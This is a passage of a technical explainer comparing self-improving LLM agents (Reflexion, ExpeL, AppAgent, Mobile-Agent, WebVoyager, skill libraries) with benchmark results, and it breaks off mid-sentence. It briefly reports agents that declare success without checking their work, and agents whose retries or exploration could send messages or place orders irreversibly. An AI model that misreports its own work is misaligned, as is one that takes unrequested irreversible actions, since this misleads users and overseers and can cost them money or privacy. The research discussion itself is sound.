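All agents in this table ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 40 | 28 |
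| Reflexion, after three retries | 54 | 40 |
| ExpeL with insights only | 50 | 36 |
| ExpeL with similar successes only | 55 | 31 |
| ExpeL, one attempt | 59 | 39 |

Reflexion received feedback after each attempt on whether it had solved the test task, but ExpeL did not, so ExpeL's nearly equal score on HotpotQA is a better result than it looks. When Zhao and colleagues let ExpeL retry failed ALFWorld games with Reflexion, its success rate reached 64% after three retries.

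In ExpeL, insights mattered more for answering questions, and similar examples mattered more for household tasks, where the agent mainly has to reproduce a sequence of commands. When the agent saw randomly chosen past successes instead of similar ones, its ALFWorld success rate fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above ReAct and below its score with insights alone. Poorly matched examples therefore seem to do harm. On WebShop, the agent scored 37% with insights alone and 38% with examples alone, and the full agent scored near the lower end of Reflexion's results.

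Zhao and colleagues also tested whether insights carry over to another kind of task. GPT-4 rewrote the list of HotpotQA insights as a short paragraph of advice for checking claims in FEVER, using a few FEVER examples as a guide. The agent then scored 70%, against 63% for ReAct. When GPT-4 rewrote the insights without those examples, the agent scored 65%. Both datasets use the same Wikipedia search tool, so the transfer was between fairly similar tasks.

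ExpeL's success rate on HotpotQA dropped from 39% to 29%, about the level of ReAct, when GPT-4 also read the agent's reflections while writing the insights. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reflections sometimes contained invented facts, much like the doubtful diagnosis in the mug game. The success rate was also lower, at 32%, when either people or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the insights.

### A stuck phone, worked through both methods

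*AnchorGUI* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that has to search for a video and gets stuck on a "Welcome to Chrome" set-up screen. It presses Back, relaunches the app and arrives at the same screen again. The continuation below is invented and applies Reflexion and ExpeL to this failure.

Under Reflexion, the evaluator first has to detect the failure. The agent alternates between two actions, so a rule that compares each action only with the previous one is never triggered, and the attempt ends at the limit of 30 actions. The self-reflection model reads the record and writes: "Pressing Back closed Chrome, and the welcome screen returned. Next time I will tap 'Use without an account', wait for the search bar and type the title." The scaffold restores the phone to its starting state and puts this note in the context. When the welcome screen appears again, the agent taps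 the button and finds the video. If the note had attributed the failure to the search terms, the second attempt would have stalled in the same place.

ExpeL would treat both attempts as practice. GPT-4 compares the failure with the success and issues an ADD: "If an app opens on a set-up screen, skip or complete it instead of pressing Back." The rule starts with a count of 2. After another pair of attempts, in which a permission request blocked the Contacts app, GPT-4 issues an EDIT that adds permission requests to the rule and raises the count to 3. In a shopping app, skipping the sign-in makes the order impossible, so GPT-4 issues a DOWNVOTE that lowers the count to 2. Later, a user asks for a museum's opening hours. The agent has never seen this task, but its prompt contains the rule and the successful Chrome search, and it gets past the welcome screen on its only attempt.

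Real notes would be messier than the invented ones, because a phone's record consists largely of screenshots. Jin and colleagues point out that the model has to find the one decisive step among dozens of similar images. Many agents replace old screens with short text summaries, which can make the welcome screen sound like an ordinary search page. In Jin and colleagues' system, the agent predicts the effect of each action before taking it. The model then compares the prediction with the new screen, and the scaffold keeps the full screenshot only where the two differ. On AndroidWorld, their agent solved 57.3% of tasks at the first attempt and 69.2% within three. Retrying alone would have produced some of that 11.9-point gain.

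### Who decides that an attempt failed?

Reflexion cannot start reflecting until something tells it that the attempt failed, and ExpeL needs the same signal to sort its practice attempts. Shinn and colleagues tested what happens without a reliable signal on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, with GPT-4:

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection, but no tests | 52% |
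| Tests, but no written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not check whether its program already worked, so it kept revising and broke some correct programs. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the direction agrees with later work. The model's tests can also miss errors. On MBPP, a set of Python exercises, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

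Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined the HotpotQA set-up, where the agent stops as soon as its answer matches the dataset's correct one, so further attempts cannot lower its accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% under these conditions, but fell to 43% after two rounds when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. A person who asks an agent a question has no answer key, so the 59% is weak evidence of how well the method works in everyday use.

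These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly in reasoning tests. *First Try Matters* (2025) analysed eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that their reflections mostly confirmed the first answer. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), asking a model to revise its own output without new information amounts to generating the output again.

A GUI agent gets new information from the screen, which shows what its actions did. But many tasks lack a checker, and agents are poor at judging their own work. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that complete a plausible series of steps and declare success without checking whether the file was saved.

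Another model can judge whether an attempt succeeded. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran Reflexion on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, with GPT-4V in place of the benchmark's checker. GPT-4V's verdicts matched the checker's 80.6% of the time. Up to three rounds of Reflexion raised the agent's success rate from about 16% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%.

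Pan and colleagues also noticed that the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the judge passes a failed attempt, the agent loses a chance to retry. If the judge fails a successful attempt, the agent has to do the task again and nearly always gets it wrong. For programming, Shinn and colleagues preferred a judge that errs towards failing correct programs, because the agent can recognise that a test is faulty and resubmit the same program. On a website, however, the agent has to repeat every step.

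Judges have improved since GPT-4V but still reject many successful attempts. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record long computer tasks, then paired some recordings with a slightly different instruction that the recording did not satisfy. For example, one instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed a pentagon, which was then coloured and exported correctly. In the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the correct ones. An agent that relied on this judge would redo more than a quarter of its successful attempts at such tasks.

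### When the app cannot be reset

A retry also has to start where the previous attempt started. ALFWorld puts every object back, and phone benchmarks restore a saved copy of an emulated phone. A real phone connected to real accounts has no such copy. In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restore the copy between attempts, allowing up to three per task. They found that explicit memory across attempts improved performance by 21.9 percentage points.

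*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which the scaffold can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email or cancel a booked ticket for a fee, but neither returns things to how they were. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives completed payments and deleted account archives as examples of actions that cannot be repaired.

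Suppose a user asks the agent to send Anna an address, and it picks the wrong Anna from the contact list. Reflexion might write a good note about checking surnames, and the second attempt would then send the address to the right person. A judge that looked only at the final screen would pass this attempt, even though the wrong Anna still has the address. A wrong verdict can be just as bad. If the agent orders a pair of shoes correctly but the judge rejects the attempt, the retry buys a second pair.

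Researchers have mostly kept such tasks out of their experiments. *PrecogUI* (2026), a GUI agent that can back out of mistakes, does this only on reversible tasks and excludes purchases and messages from its autonomous tests. Bai and colleagues list irreversible actions among the open questions in their comparison of retry methods.

ExpeL avoids part of the problem because it can do all its retrying on an emulator or a test account before it touches a real device or account. Zhao and colleagues point out that self-reflection methods assume repeatable tasks and feedback at test time, whereas ExpeL needs neither once practice is over. But its practice tasks must resemble the real ones, and it still failed 41% of the ALFWorld games, with one attempt at each. *PrecogUI* recommends that the agent ask the user to confirm before making a purchase or sending a message.

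## How did AppAgent and its contemporaries operate a screen?

AppAgent, which Zhang and colleagues at Tencent released in December 2023, practises on real phone apps, whereas ExpeL's agents practised in text environments. It presses buttons, writes down what each one does, and reads these notes when a user gives it a task. Its base model is GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Several other teams built screen agents on GPT-4V within a few months, and they all found that it could describe the right button in a screenshot but was bad at giving the button's position.

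### Numbers in place of coordinates

To tap a button, a program needs the coordinates of a point on the screen. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V struggled to produce coordinates, so they designed AppAgent not to require them from the model.

At each step, the scaffold collects a screenshot and an XML file from an Android phone. The XML file lists the elements on the screen and their positions. As in the Settings example, the scaffold then draws numbers on the interactive elements in the screenshot, here in semi-transparent type. The model answers with a number, and the scaffold taps the element with that number.

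The scaffold numbers the elements afresh on each screen, so it also gives each element a lasting identifier to recognise it by later. If the XML file contains a resource ID, a name that the app's developers gave the element, the scaffold uses that. Otherwise it combines the element's class, size and content. AppAgent stores its notes under these identifiers, so they have the same weakness as the locators in web scripts. If the developers rename a button, the scaffold will not find the note about it, although the model can still see the button.

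The model can call six functions:

| Function | Effect |
|---|---|
| `tap(element)` | Taps the element with that number |
| `long_press(element)` | Presses it for one second |
| `swipe(element, direction, dist)` | Swipes on it up, down, left or right, over a short, medium or long distance |
| `text(text)` | Enters text directly into an input field |
| `back()` | Returns to the previous page |
| `exit()` | Ends the task |

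The `text` function enters text directly, so the agent doesn't have to tap each letter on the on-screen keyboard. None of the functions allows two-finger gestures or irregular ones, such as drawing a curve. They also don't allow taps on a spot that has no number, though Zhang and colleagues demonstrate tapping and swiping anywhere on the screen in examples on the project's website.

Zhang and colleagues contrast AppAgent with assistants such as Siri, which work through functions inside the operating system. They argue that an agent without such access can operate any app. AppAgent needs nothing from the app's internals, but it needs Android to supply the XML file, and some screens have no useful one.

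### Learning an app by pressing its buttons

GPT-4V could already understand simple interfaces in popular apps. It had more trouble with new apps and unusual icons, and Zhang and colleagues designed an exploration phase to deal with these. The scaffold gives the agent a practice task in the app and up to 40 steps. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model chooses an element and an action.
2. The scaffold carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
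3. The model compares the screens from before and after, and describes what the element does.
4. The scaffold saves the description under the element's identifier. If a note already exists, the model revises it.

When the agent lands on a page that has little to do with the app's purpose, such as an advertisement, it goes back. Exploration ends when the agent completes the task. Zhang and colleagues preferred exploring through tasks to systematically trying every button, because it keeps the agent to the parts of the app that matter. As a result, the notes cover only the buttons the agent pressed during its practice tasks.

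*AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions its model follows when writing notes about screen elements. The model should describe the element's general function in one or two sentences. If tapping an element opens a chat with John, the note should mention a chat window but not John, because his name would be wrong for every other row in the list of chats. The note must also leave out the element's number, which would be wrong on the next screen.

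These notes are easier to write than Reflexion's because the model only has to compare screenshots from before and after a single action, not diagnose a whole failed attempt. It can still make mistakes, such as attributing a pop-up to a button because it appeared just after the tap. In the instructions for the released code, Zhang and colleagues advise users to inspect the notes and correct them by hand if necessary. Exploring a real account is also risky, because an agent that learns what a button does by pressing it may send a message or place an order.

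AppAgent can also learn by watching a person operate the app, recording only the elements and actions that the person uses. This keeps the agent off irrelevant pages and lets the person demonstrate complicated functions that the agent might not discover alone.

### One step in the Clock app

After exploration, the agent enters the deployment phase and carries out a user's request. In one demonstration by Li and colleagues, the task is to set an alarm for 12:30 pm every Friday and disable its vibration. The example below follows AppAgent's procedure, but its details are invented.

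During exploration, the agent tapped a small arrow beside an alarm, and the row expanded to show the days of the week and a vibration switch. The model compared the screens before and after the tap and wrote: "Tapping this area opens the day and vibration settings of an alarm."

In deployment, the agent has already created the alarm and is back on the list of alarms. The scaffold captures the screen, numbers its nine interactive elements and searches the notes for each of them. It finds three notes. It puts them into the prompt with the numbered screenshot, the user's request, the descriptions of the functions and a summary of the steps so far. The model's reply has four parts:

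- **Observation:** The Clock app shows two alarms. The one for 12:30 pm is set for tomorrow only.
- **Thought:** The alarm has to repeat on Fridays without vibrating. According to the notes, element 7 opens these settings.
- **Action:** `tap(7)`
- **Summary:** I created an alarm for 12:30 pm and opened its settings.

The scaffold finds the rectangle of element 7 in the XML file, taps it and captures the next screen, where the number 7 may label a different element, such as Friday or the vibration switch. Li and colleagues' published instructions therefore forbid numbers in the summary as well.

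The first three parts follow ReAct. The fourth, the summary, is the agent's memory, because the next prompt contains the summary and the new screenshot but not the old screenshots. This keeps the context short, but if the agent needs a detail from an earlier screen, that detail must already be in the summary.

Without the note, the model would have had to guess what the arrow does. It would probably guess correctly in a clock app, but it would have fewer clues about an unlabelled icon in a photo editor or an unfamiliar shopping app.

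### One task, then 22, then 43

Zhang and colleagues tested AppAgent on 45 tasks in nine apps, including Google Maps, Gmail, Telegram, Spotify and Clock. The agent failed a task if it did not finish within ten steps. People judged the outcomes, according to a survey of GUI agents by Wang and colleagues.

| Notes | Actions | Tasks solved (of 45) | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
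| None | Raw, with coordinates | 1 | 2.2% | 4.0 |
| None | Numbered elements | 22 | 48.9% | 6.9 |
| From the agent's own exploration | Numbered elements | 33 | 73.3% | 4.4 |
| From watching a person | Numbered elements | 38 | 84.4% | 5.1 |
| Written by people | Numbered elements | 43 | 95.6% | 5.5 |

The last column counts successful tasks only, so the 4.0 in the first row comes from a single task.

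Zhang and colleagues used the same model in all five rows, so θ in the policy π_θ(*a* | *c_t*) stayed fixed while the action space and the context changed. The number of solved tasks rose from 1 to 43, so a weak result from a prompted agent may be poor evidence of what its model could do with a better interface and better notes.

The largest gain, from 1 task to 22, came from the action space alone. *Mobile-Agent-v2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also found that GPT-4V could hardly operate a phone by itself. When the test tasks were split into single steps, GPT-4V got 2.7% of the steps in the easier tasks right without a scaffold and 92.7% right inside the paper's scaffold.

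With its own notes, the agent completed another 11 tasks. Some of this gain may come from the ten-step limit. Without notes, the agent averaged 6.9 steps on the tasks it completed, so it may have run out of steps on others that it would have finished with a higher limit.

The other differences are small. Demonstrations beat the agent's own exploration by five tasks, and notes written by people beat demonstrations by another five. All the versions attempted the same tasks, so the informative cases are those that one version solved and the other did not. Even in the most favourable case for demonstrations, where they won five such tasks and lost none, the evidence that they are better would be weak, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 16 tries. Zhang and colleagues also scored how close the agent's final page came to the goal, including on failed tasks. Exploration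 scored higher than demonstrations on this measure, 5.1 to 4.7.

Five tasks per app is a small sample of what an app can do, and the apps are among the best known. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the agent explored the apps with the test tasks or with different ones. If some were the same, the agent's notes would cover exactly the buttons it needed for those tasks. They also tested only one model, so the table can't show how AppAgent would do with a weaker or stronger one.

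Tasks in a tenth app, the photo editor Lightroom, had no clear right answers. The agent received five photos with faults such as overexposure, and the instruction "fix this image until it looks good to you". People then ranked the edits from three versions of the agent. The version with notes written by people had an average rank of 1.75, with lower being better, the version that had watched a person 1.95, and the version without notes 2.30. The version that had watched a person used the most editing tools, 5.8 per photo against 4.0 for the top-ranked version, so using more tools did not mean a better rank.

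### Reading the numbers

Set-of-mark prompting means drawing numbers on an image so that a model can refer to its parts. A few weeks after the technique was introduced, *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied it in MM-Navigator, a phone agent that uses GPT-4V almost directly, with no exploration phase and no notes about apps. At each step, GPT-4V receives a plain screenshot, a numbered copy and its own summary of the steps so far.

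Yan and colleagues tested where such an agent goes wrong, using 110 instructions for iPhone screens split into two halves. For the first half, GPT-4V only had to describe the right action in words, and 50 of its 55 descriptions were correct. For the second half, it had to pick the right number on a marked screenshot, and 41 of its 55 choices were correct. Because the halves contain different instructions, the gap of 16 percentage points only roughly measures how much harder picking is than describing.

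Some of the wrong picks were misreadings. When asked for the ChatGPT app, the model chose mark 15, but the app had mark 5. In other cases, the right target had no mark, as on a screen where the "+" icon was unmarked and the model picked another number. An agent that can act only on numbered elements depends on the program that numbers them.

Web pages make this harder because they hold far more elements than phone screens. Zheng and colleagues built the web agent SeeAct on GPT-4V. It describes the next action in words and then has to find the matching element. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of finding it on saved web pages. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct steps across three groups of 30 tasks.

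| How the agent finds the element | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V describes the element's text and type, and a program searches the page's code | 12–19% |
| GPT-4V picks a number drawn on the screenshot | 14–24% |
| GPT-4V picks from a written list of candidates | 33–42% |
| A person finds the element that GPT-4V described | 62–65% |

Zheng and colleagues then examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but picked the wrong number. In 54 of them, the target had no box or number, and the model made up a number when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but gave another box's number.

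SeeAct had GPT-4V pick page elements from a written list. A small trained model ranked the elements, and GPT-4V chose among the top 50 in groups of 17. On live websites, this version completed 37.8% of 90 tasks, compared with 51.1% when GPT-4V had people locate the elements for it.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the numbers but adds text. It outlines and numbers the interactive elements on a web page, then sends GPT-4V the type and wording of each one along with the screenshot. The model can therefore identify number 12 as a search button without having to read the label from the image. WebVoyager uses simple rules to find the interactive elements in the page's code, so it needs no trained ranking model.

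WebVoyager, which used screenshots, completed 59.1% of 643 tasks across 15 live websites. A version that received only a text description of each page completed 40.1%. The screenshots helped most on pages with calendars and other complicated controls. On Google Flights, WebVoyager completed 59.5% of tasks and the text version 7.1%. On the recipe site Allrecipes, which is mostly text, the text version did slightly better, at 55.6% against 53.3%.

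WebVoyager, which combines numbered labels with text, did about as well as SeeAct, which chooses from a written list. On 50 tasks from SeeAct's online test, WebVoyager completed 30% and SeeAct 26%, a difference of two tasks. The systems differ in other ways too, so we can't conclude from this result that adding text made the numbered labels work.

Numeric labels can also be confused with numbers already on the screen. He et al. found that WebVoyager sometimes mistook a calendar date for a label, so when looking for the 14th it might click whichever element was labeled 14. Li et al. report the same confusion on phones and suggest that people explore and document such screens beforehand.

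### Screens without a list of elements

AppAgent reads screen elements from the XML file, while SeeAct and WebVoyager read them from a page's code. Wang and colleagues built Mobile-Agent for cases where the agent has no permission to read such files, so it works from the screenshot alone, using separate programs to recognise text and icons.

To tap some text, such as "Add to cart", the model names the text and a text-recognition program searches the screenshot for it. What happens next depends on the number of matches:

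- With no match, the scaffold asks the model to choose other text or another action.
- With one match, it taps the centre of that text.
- With a few, it cuts out each region with some of its surroundings and asks the model to choose between the pictures.
- With many, it asks the model to name different text.

To tap an icon, the model describes its shape, colour and rough position, such as the top right. One program finds all the icons on the screen, and another compares each with the description. The scaffold taps the closest match.

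GPT-4V thus decides what to tap, and the other programs locate it. But these programs also make mistakes, and cannot detect whether an icon responds to a tap. Li and colleagues point out that an agent relying on them may waste steps tapping decorative icons, whereas an XML file lists which elements are clickable.

Wang and colleagues tested Mobile-Agent with 33 instructions, three for each of ten apps and three that each needed two apps. For most apps, the third instruction was deliberately vague, such as "I want to listen music to relax", so the agent had to work out which app to use. Mobile-Agent completed 28 of the 33. On average, it took somewhat more steps than a person, for instance 4.9 against 4.2 on the simplest instructions.

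### Keeping track of a long task

WebVoyager most often failed by getting stuck and running out of its 15 steps. This accounted for 44.4% of the failures that He and colleagues labelled, compared with 24.8% for problems in reading the page or choosing an element. The agent would browse irrelevant search results, or keep trying to scroll an area too small to scroll. Like ReAct's agents, it tended to repeat its mistakes. He and colleagues blame this partly on the scaffold, which keeps only the last three screenshots because too many old pages might confuse the agent.

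Wang, Xu and colleagues saw that kind of confusion on phones, where a single agent lost track of the task as old screenshots and actions accumulated in the context. Mobile-Agent-v2 divides the work among three roles, each a GPT-4 model with its own prompt.

After each action, the planner updates a short text about which parts of the task are done, but it receives no screenshots. The decision-maker receives this text and the current screen, chooses the next action, and saves to memory anything it will need later. When writing a sports report, for example, it saves the match result before opening the notes app. The reflector compares the screens from before and after each action. If the action opened an irrelevant page, such as a chat with the wrong contact, the scaffold goes back. If nothing changed, the agent tries again from the same screen. The scaffold leaves both kinds of failed action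 out of the history so that the model does not imitate them.

Unlike Reflexion, the reflector looks for mistakes during the attempt, and the scaffold can often undo them by going back a page.

The model in Mobile-Agent-v2 also writes coordinates, in commands such as `Tap (x, y)`. The scaffold lists each piece of text and each icon with its position, so the model copies the coordinates instead of estimating them.

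Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the new system and the original Mobile-Agent on 88 instructions, half in English and half in another language. They also removed the parts one at a time to find out what each contributed. The table converts their percentages into numbers of instructions.

| Version | Basic (44) | Advanced (44) | All (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 39 | 27 | 66 |
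| Without the planner | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Without the memory | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Without the reflector | 38 | 24 | 62 |

The planner was the most important component of Mobile-Agent-v2. Without it, the system did no better than Mobile-Agent, even though it still had its reflector, its memory and the better list of screen elements. This fits the diagnosis that a long, cluttered history was the main problem. Mobile-Agent's errors also tended to occur late in a task, while Mobile-Agent-v2's did not.

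Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 12 fewer instructions without its memory. Only 8 of the 88 instructions involved more than one app, so the memory must also have helped within single apps. Wang, Xu and colleagues mention that it sometimes recorded the positions of important buttons. The system completed only four more instructions with the reflector than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Mobile-Agent-v2 also makes three calls to a large model for every action, while Mobile-Agent normally makes one.

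### What AppAgent v2 changed

Li and colleagues released AppAgent v2 in August 2024, partly to fix AppAgent's reliance on the XML file. Video players, games and apps with custom icons often contain controls that the file doesn't list. The new agent still starts with the XML file. If none of the numbered elements can do the job, the scaffold runs text recognition and icon detection on the screenshot and numbers what it finds. Li and colleagues made this the second choice because the agent can't tell from a picture whether an icon responds to a tap. Neither method finds controls that stay hidden until someone touches the screen, such as a video's fast-forward button.

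AppAgent v2 also reorganised the notes so that each entry contains an element's identifier, text, colour, shape, position and function. The scaffold turns entries into vectors and retrieves the most relevant one, much as ExpeL retrieves similar past successes. It can search by the text on a button as well as by its identifier, which should help with elements that have no resource ID. The agent also keeps updating the notes while it works for the user, whereas AppAgent writes them only during exploration.

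After each action during exploration, the model now judges whether the action was a mistake that requires going back, had no effect, changed something without advancing the task, or succeeded. The scaffold keeps a list of useless actions and shows it to the model so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

Another addition deals with actions the agent cannot undo. Before a step that involves a password, a payment or other private information, the agent stops and hands the phone to the user, who completes the step and types "finish" to let the agent continue. This protection depends on the model recognising the sensitive screen.

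Even in AppAgent v2, each note describes one element and does not record which pages lead to which, so an agent may know what each button does but not how to reach a page five taps away. *PG-Agent* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns recorded attempts into a map of the app, with pages as points and actions as the links between them. The agent finds the current page on the map and looks up what it can reach from there, including by routes that combine parts of different recordings.

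On AppAgent's own benchmark, AppAgent v2 (2024) succeeded on 84.4% of tasks after exploring alone and on 93.3% after a person had guided the exploration. Li and colleagues compare these results with 73.3% and 84.4% for AppAgent, but those figures come from the 2023 paper and were already months old. The apps had probably changed in the meantime, and Li and colleagues used an Android 15 emulator.

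AppAgent v2 also completed all 33 of Mobile-Agent's instructions without any notes, but that test had already become too easy to separate good agents. Wang, Xu and colleagues' second system could reach 99% on it, so they replaced it with harder instructions. Each team largely made its own tests, and *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark for phone agents, describes comparing such agents fairly as essential but difficult.

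If the benchmark still had 45 tasks, 93.3% is 42 of them, four more than AppAgent solved after watching a person. But Li and colleagues leave out of their table the best result from 2023, the 43 tasks that the original AppAgent solved with notes written by people.

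## How much of the performance came from hand-written material?

AppAgent's best result, 43 tasks out of 45, depended on notes people had written about each app. People also wrote material for the other three systems, though it is less visible. A dash in the table means the paper describes no such material.

| | ReAct | Reflexion | ExpeL | AppAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example trajectories | 6 for HotpotQA, 3 for FEVER, 18 for ALFWorld, 1 for WebShop | Examples of the task and of a reflection | The same examples, plus a second WebShop purchase | – |
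| Task rules | Task descriptions; a match between examples and task type | A prompt for writing reflections | A prompt for maintaining the list of insights | Practice tasks; a prompt for writing notes |
| Action functions | Three Wikipedia commands | As in ReAct | As in ReAct | Six functions for Android |
| Failure rules | Stop searching after seven steps without an answer | Stop after repeated or too many actions; a checker for each benchmark | Limits of 7, 15 or 20 steps | Limit of ten steps; go back from irrelevant pages |
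| App documents | – | – | – | Notes on screen elements, in one version |
| Demonstrations | – | – | – | A person operating the app, in one version |

ExpeL's agent collects its own experience, but it starts with hand-written material. Zhao and colleagues reused the prompts and worked examples from ReAct and Reflexion, and added the hand-written examples to the experience pool before the first practice run.

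Much of this material is useless in a new app or website. ReAct's Wikipedia commands don't work on a shopping site, and its examples cover only the tasks they came from. Reflexion's limit of 30 actions suits ALFWorld but could cut off a long task on a phone. AppAgent's functions work in any Android app, so people had to write them only once, but each new app needs its own documents, demonstrations or round of exploration.

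A redesigned screen invalidates less of the material. Functions, general rules, and notes on elements that kept their identifier and behaviour remain valid. Someone has to rewrite the notes on the changed elements and re-record any demonstration that used them.

In AppAgent's tests, the hand-written functions added 21 solved tasks, and the hand-written documents added another 21. People wrote the functions once, but they would have to write new documents for each app.

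### Ten rules by people, thirteen by GPT-4

Of the four papers, only ExpeL compares general advice written by people with advice written by a model. People studied the agent's successful and failed practice attempts on HotpotQA and wrote rules to prevent its most common mistakes. The GPT-3.5 Turbo agent then answered 100 questions with different sets of advice in its prompt.

| Who wrote the insights | Correct answers |
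|---|---|
| Nobody (ReAct) | 28% |
| People | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |

The hand-written rules may have added even less than the four-point gain over ReAct in the table. Unlike ReAct, ExpeL also inserts similar past successes as worked examples, and it scored 31% with those examples but no insights. The agent with hand-written rules probably had the examples too, because Zhao and colleagues describe it as a variant of ExpeL. If so, the rules added about one point.

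The paper prints ten of the human rules and thirteen of GPT-4's. Half of the human rules are prohibitions, such as not inventing commands, not repeating a query and not asking a user for help. GPT-4's rules are mostly about method, such as splitting a complex question into simpler searches, keeping a separate record for each thing in a comparison and checking the answer against the results. The human list has no rule about splitting questions, although splitting suits HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. The people who wrote the human rules were trying to stop mistakes they had seen, which may be why they wrote so little about how to search well.

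Only one hand-written list was tested, from one team, and it trailed GPT-4's list by about seven questions, so the experiment does not show that people write worse advice in general. When GPT-4 extracted insights from the original worked examples alone, the agent did no better than ReAct, which shows that whoever writes the advice needs practice attempts to learn from.

### Advice and facts

In AppAgent, hand-written notes worked better than the agent's own. One likely reason is that the notes record facts about particular apps, such as that a small arrow opens an alarm's vibration setting. If such a fact is missing from θ, good reasoning will not always supply it, but anyone who knows the app can write it down in a sentence. ExpeL's rules are general advice, and the base model's training data includes a great deal of advice about searching, so a new rule mostly repeats something already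 in θ.

In ExpeL, people and GPT-4 wrote from the same kind of evidence, the agent's own attempts, but in AppAgent the agent knew only the buttons it had pressed in practice, while a person could draw on everything they knew about the app. Zhang and colleagues call the human-written document an "oracle benchmark", meaning an upper limit for the other versions and not a typical manual.

GPT-4V also had to write its notes from screenshots, which it could misread, whereas GPT-4 in ExpeL worked from text. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we cannot say how much each contributed.

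### 478 skills for Windows

If people are best at supplying facts about particular apps, somebody has to write those facts for every app. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work that is. Their team at Microsoft built a library of 478 skills for Windows. Each skill covers one small intention in one application. It has slots for details such as a file name, and a graph of the clicks and keystrokes that carry out the intention. The builders had to foresee common variations, such as a different menu layout or an unexpected dialog box, and add branches to the graph for them.

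Twenty-nine of these skills are basic actions that work anywhere. The other 449 cover 16 applications and websites, an average of about 28 each, including 42 for Word, 18 for Excel and 7 for Paint. At that rate, a hundred applications would need about 2,800 skills, which the builders would have to update after every redesign. When the team ran the skills, 76.4% of the runs succeeded, ranging from 50% on Amazon to 100% in Excel.

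Some of the knowledge an agent needs is private. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to "submit my reimbursement". The agent needs to know which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submitting, and none of this is in the request. An outside expert could not write those instructions, and a base model could not have learned them from public text.

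One reply is that much of the expert material already exists. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) builds one skill per application from the vendor's documentation and by exploring the live program, and the agent looks up the topics it needs during a task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, each a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. An agent first reads only a skill's name and short description, and opens the rest if it seems useful.

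A large collection of skills creates a new problem, because the agent has to find the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on tasks from *SkillsBench*. Performance was highest when the scaffold instructed the agent to load the skills that people had chosen for the task. It dropped substantially when the agent had to decide whether to load them, and again when irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000 were also available.

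The other reply is that agents can write their own notes, as ExpeL and AppAgent did. Experiments since 2024 have tested this with much stronger models.

### Notes written before trying

*SkillsBench* contains 87 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, such as analysing company filings and detecting network intrusions, and a script checks each result. Contributors took skills from public repositories or drew on their own professional experience, so people chose all the skills but did not necessarily write every line. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This increase somewhat overstates the benefit of skills, because the maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

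For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write the skills. One session read the task and wrote instructions for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
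| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The model did worse with skills it had written itself than with no skills. Li and colleagues examined a sample of the runs and found several causes, only some of which concern the quality of the writing. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the solving session never opened the skills. In one Claude Code task, the writing session used up the run before the solving session had produced an answer, although it had already made a correct file and left it in a temporary folder.

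In other runs the agent followed a skill that was wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both solving runs then reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Even this example is ambiguous, because ten days later the maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too.

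The model had little chance to write good notes because it had not attempted the task and could only guess where the difficulties were. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the model wrote each skill for a single task that it already knew and used it immediately, which is not how people use a manual. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports earlier figures from the same benchmark that put the loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points. The result evidently depends a good deal on the models and the procedure.

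### Notes revised after trying

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, let a model test its notes. They used 83 *SkillsBench* tasks and the model GPT-6 Luna, both for writing the skills and for using them. Each skill starts as a template that identifies the task and contains no advice. The model then improves it in rounds:

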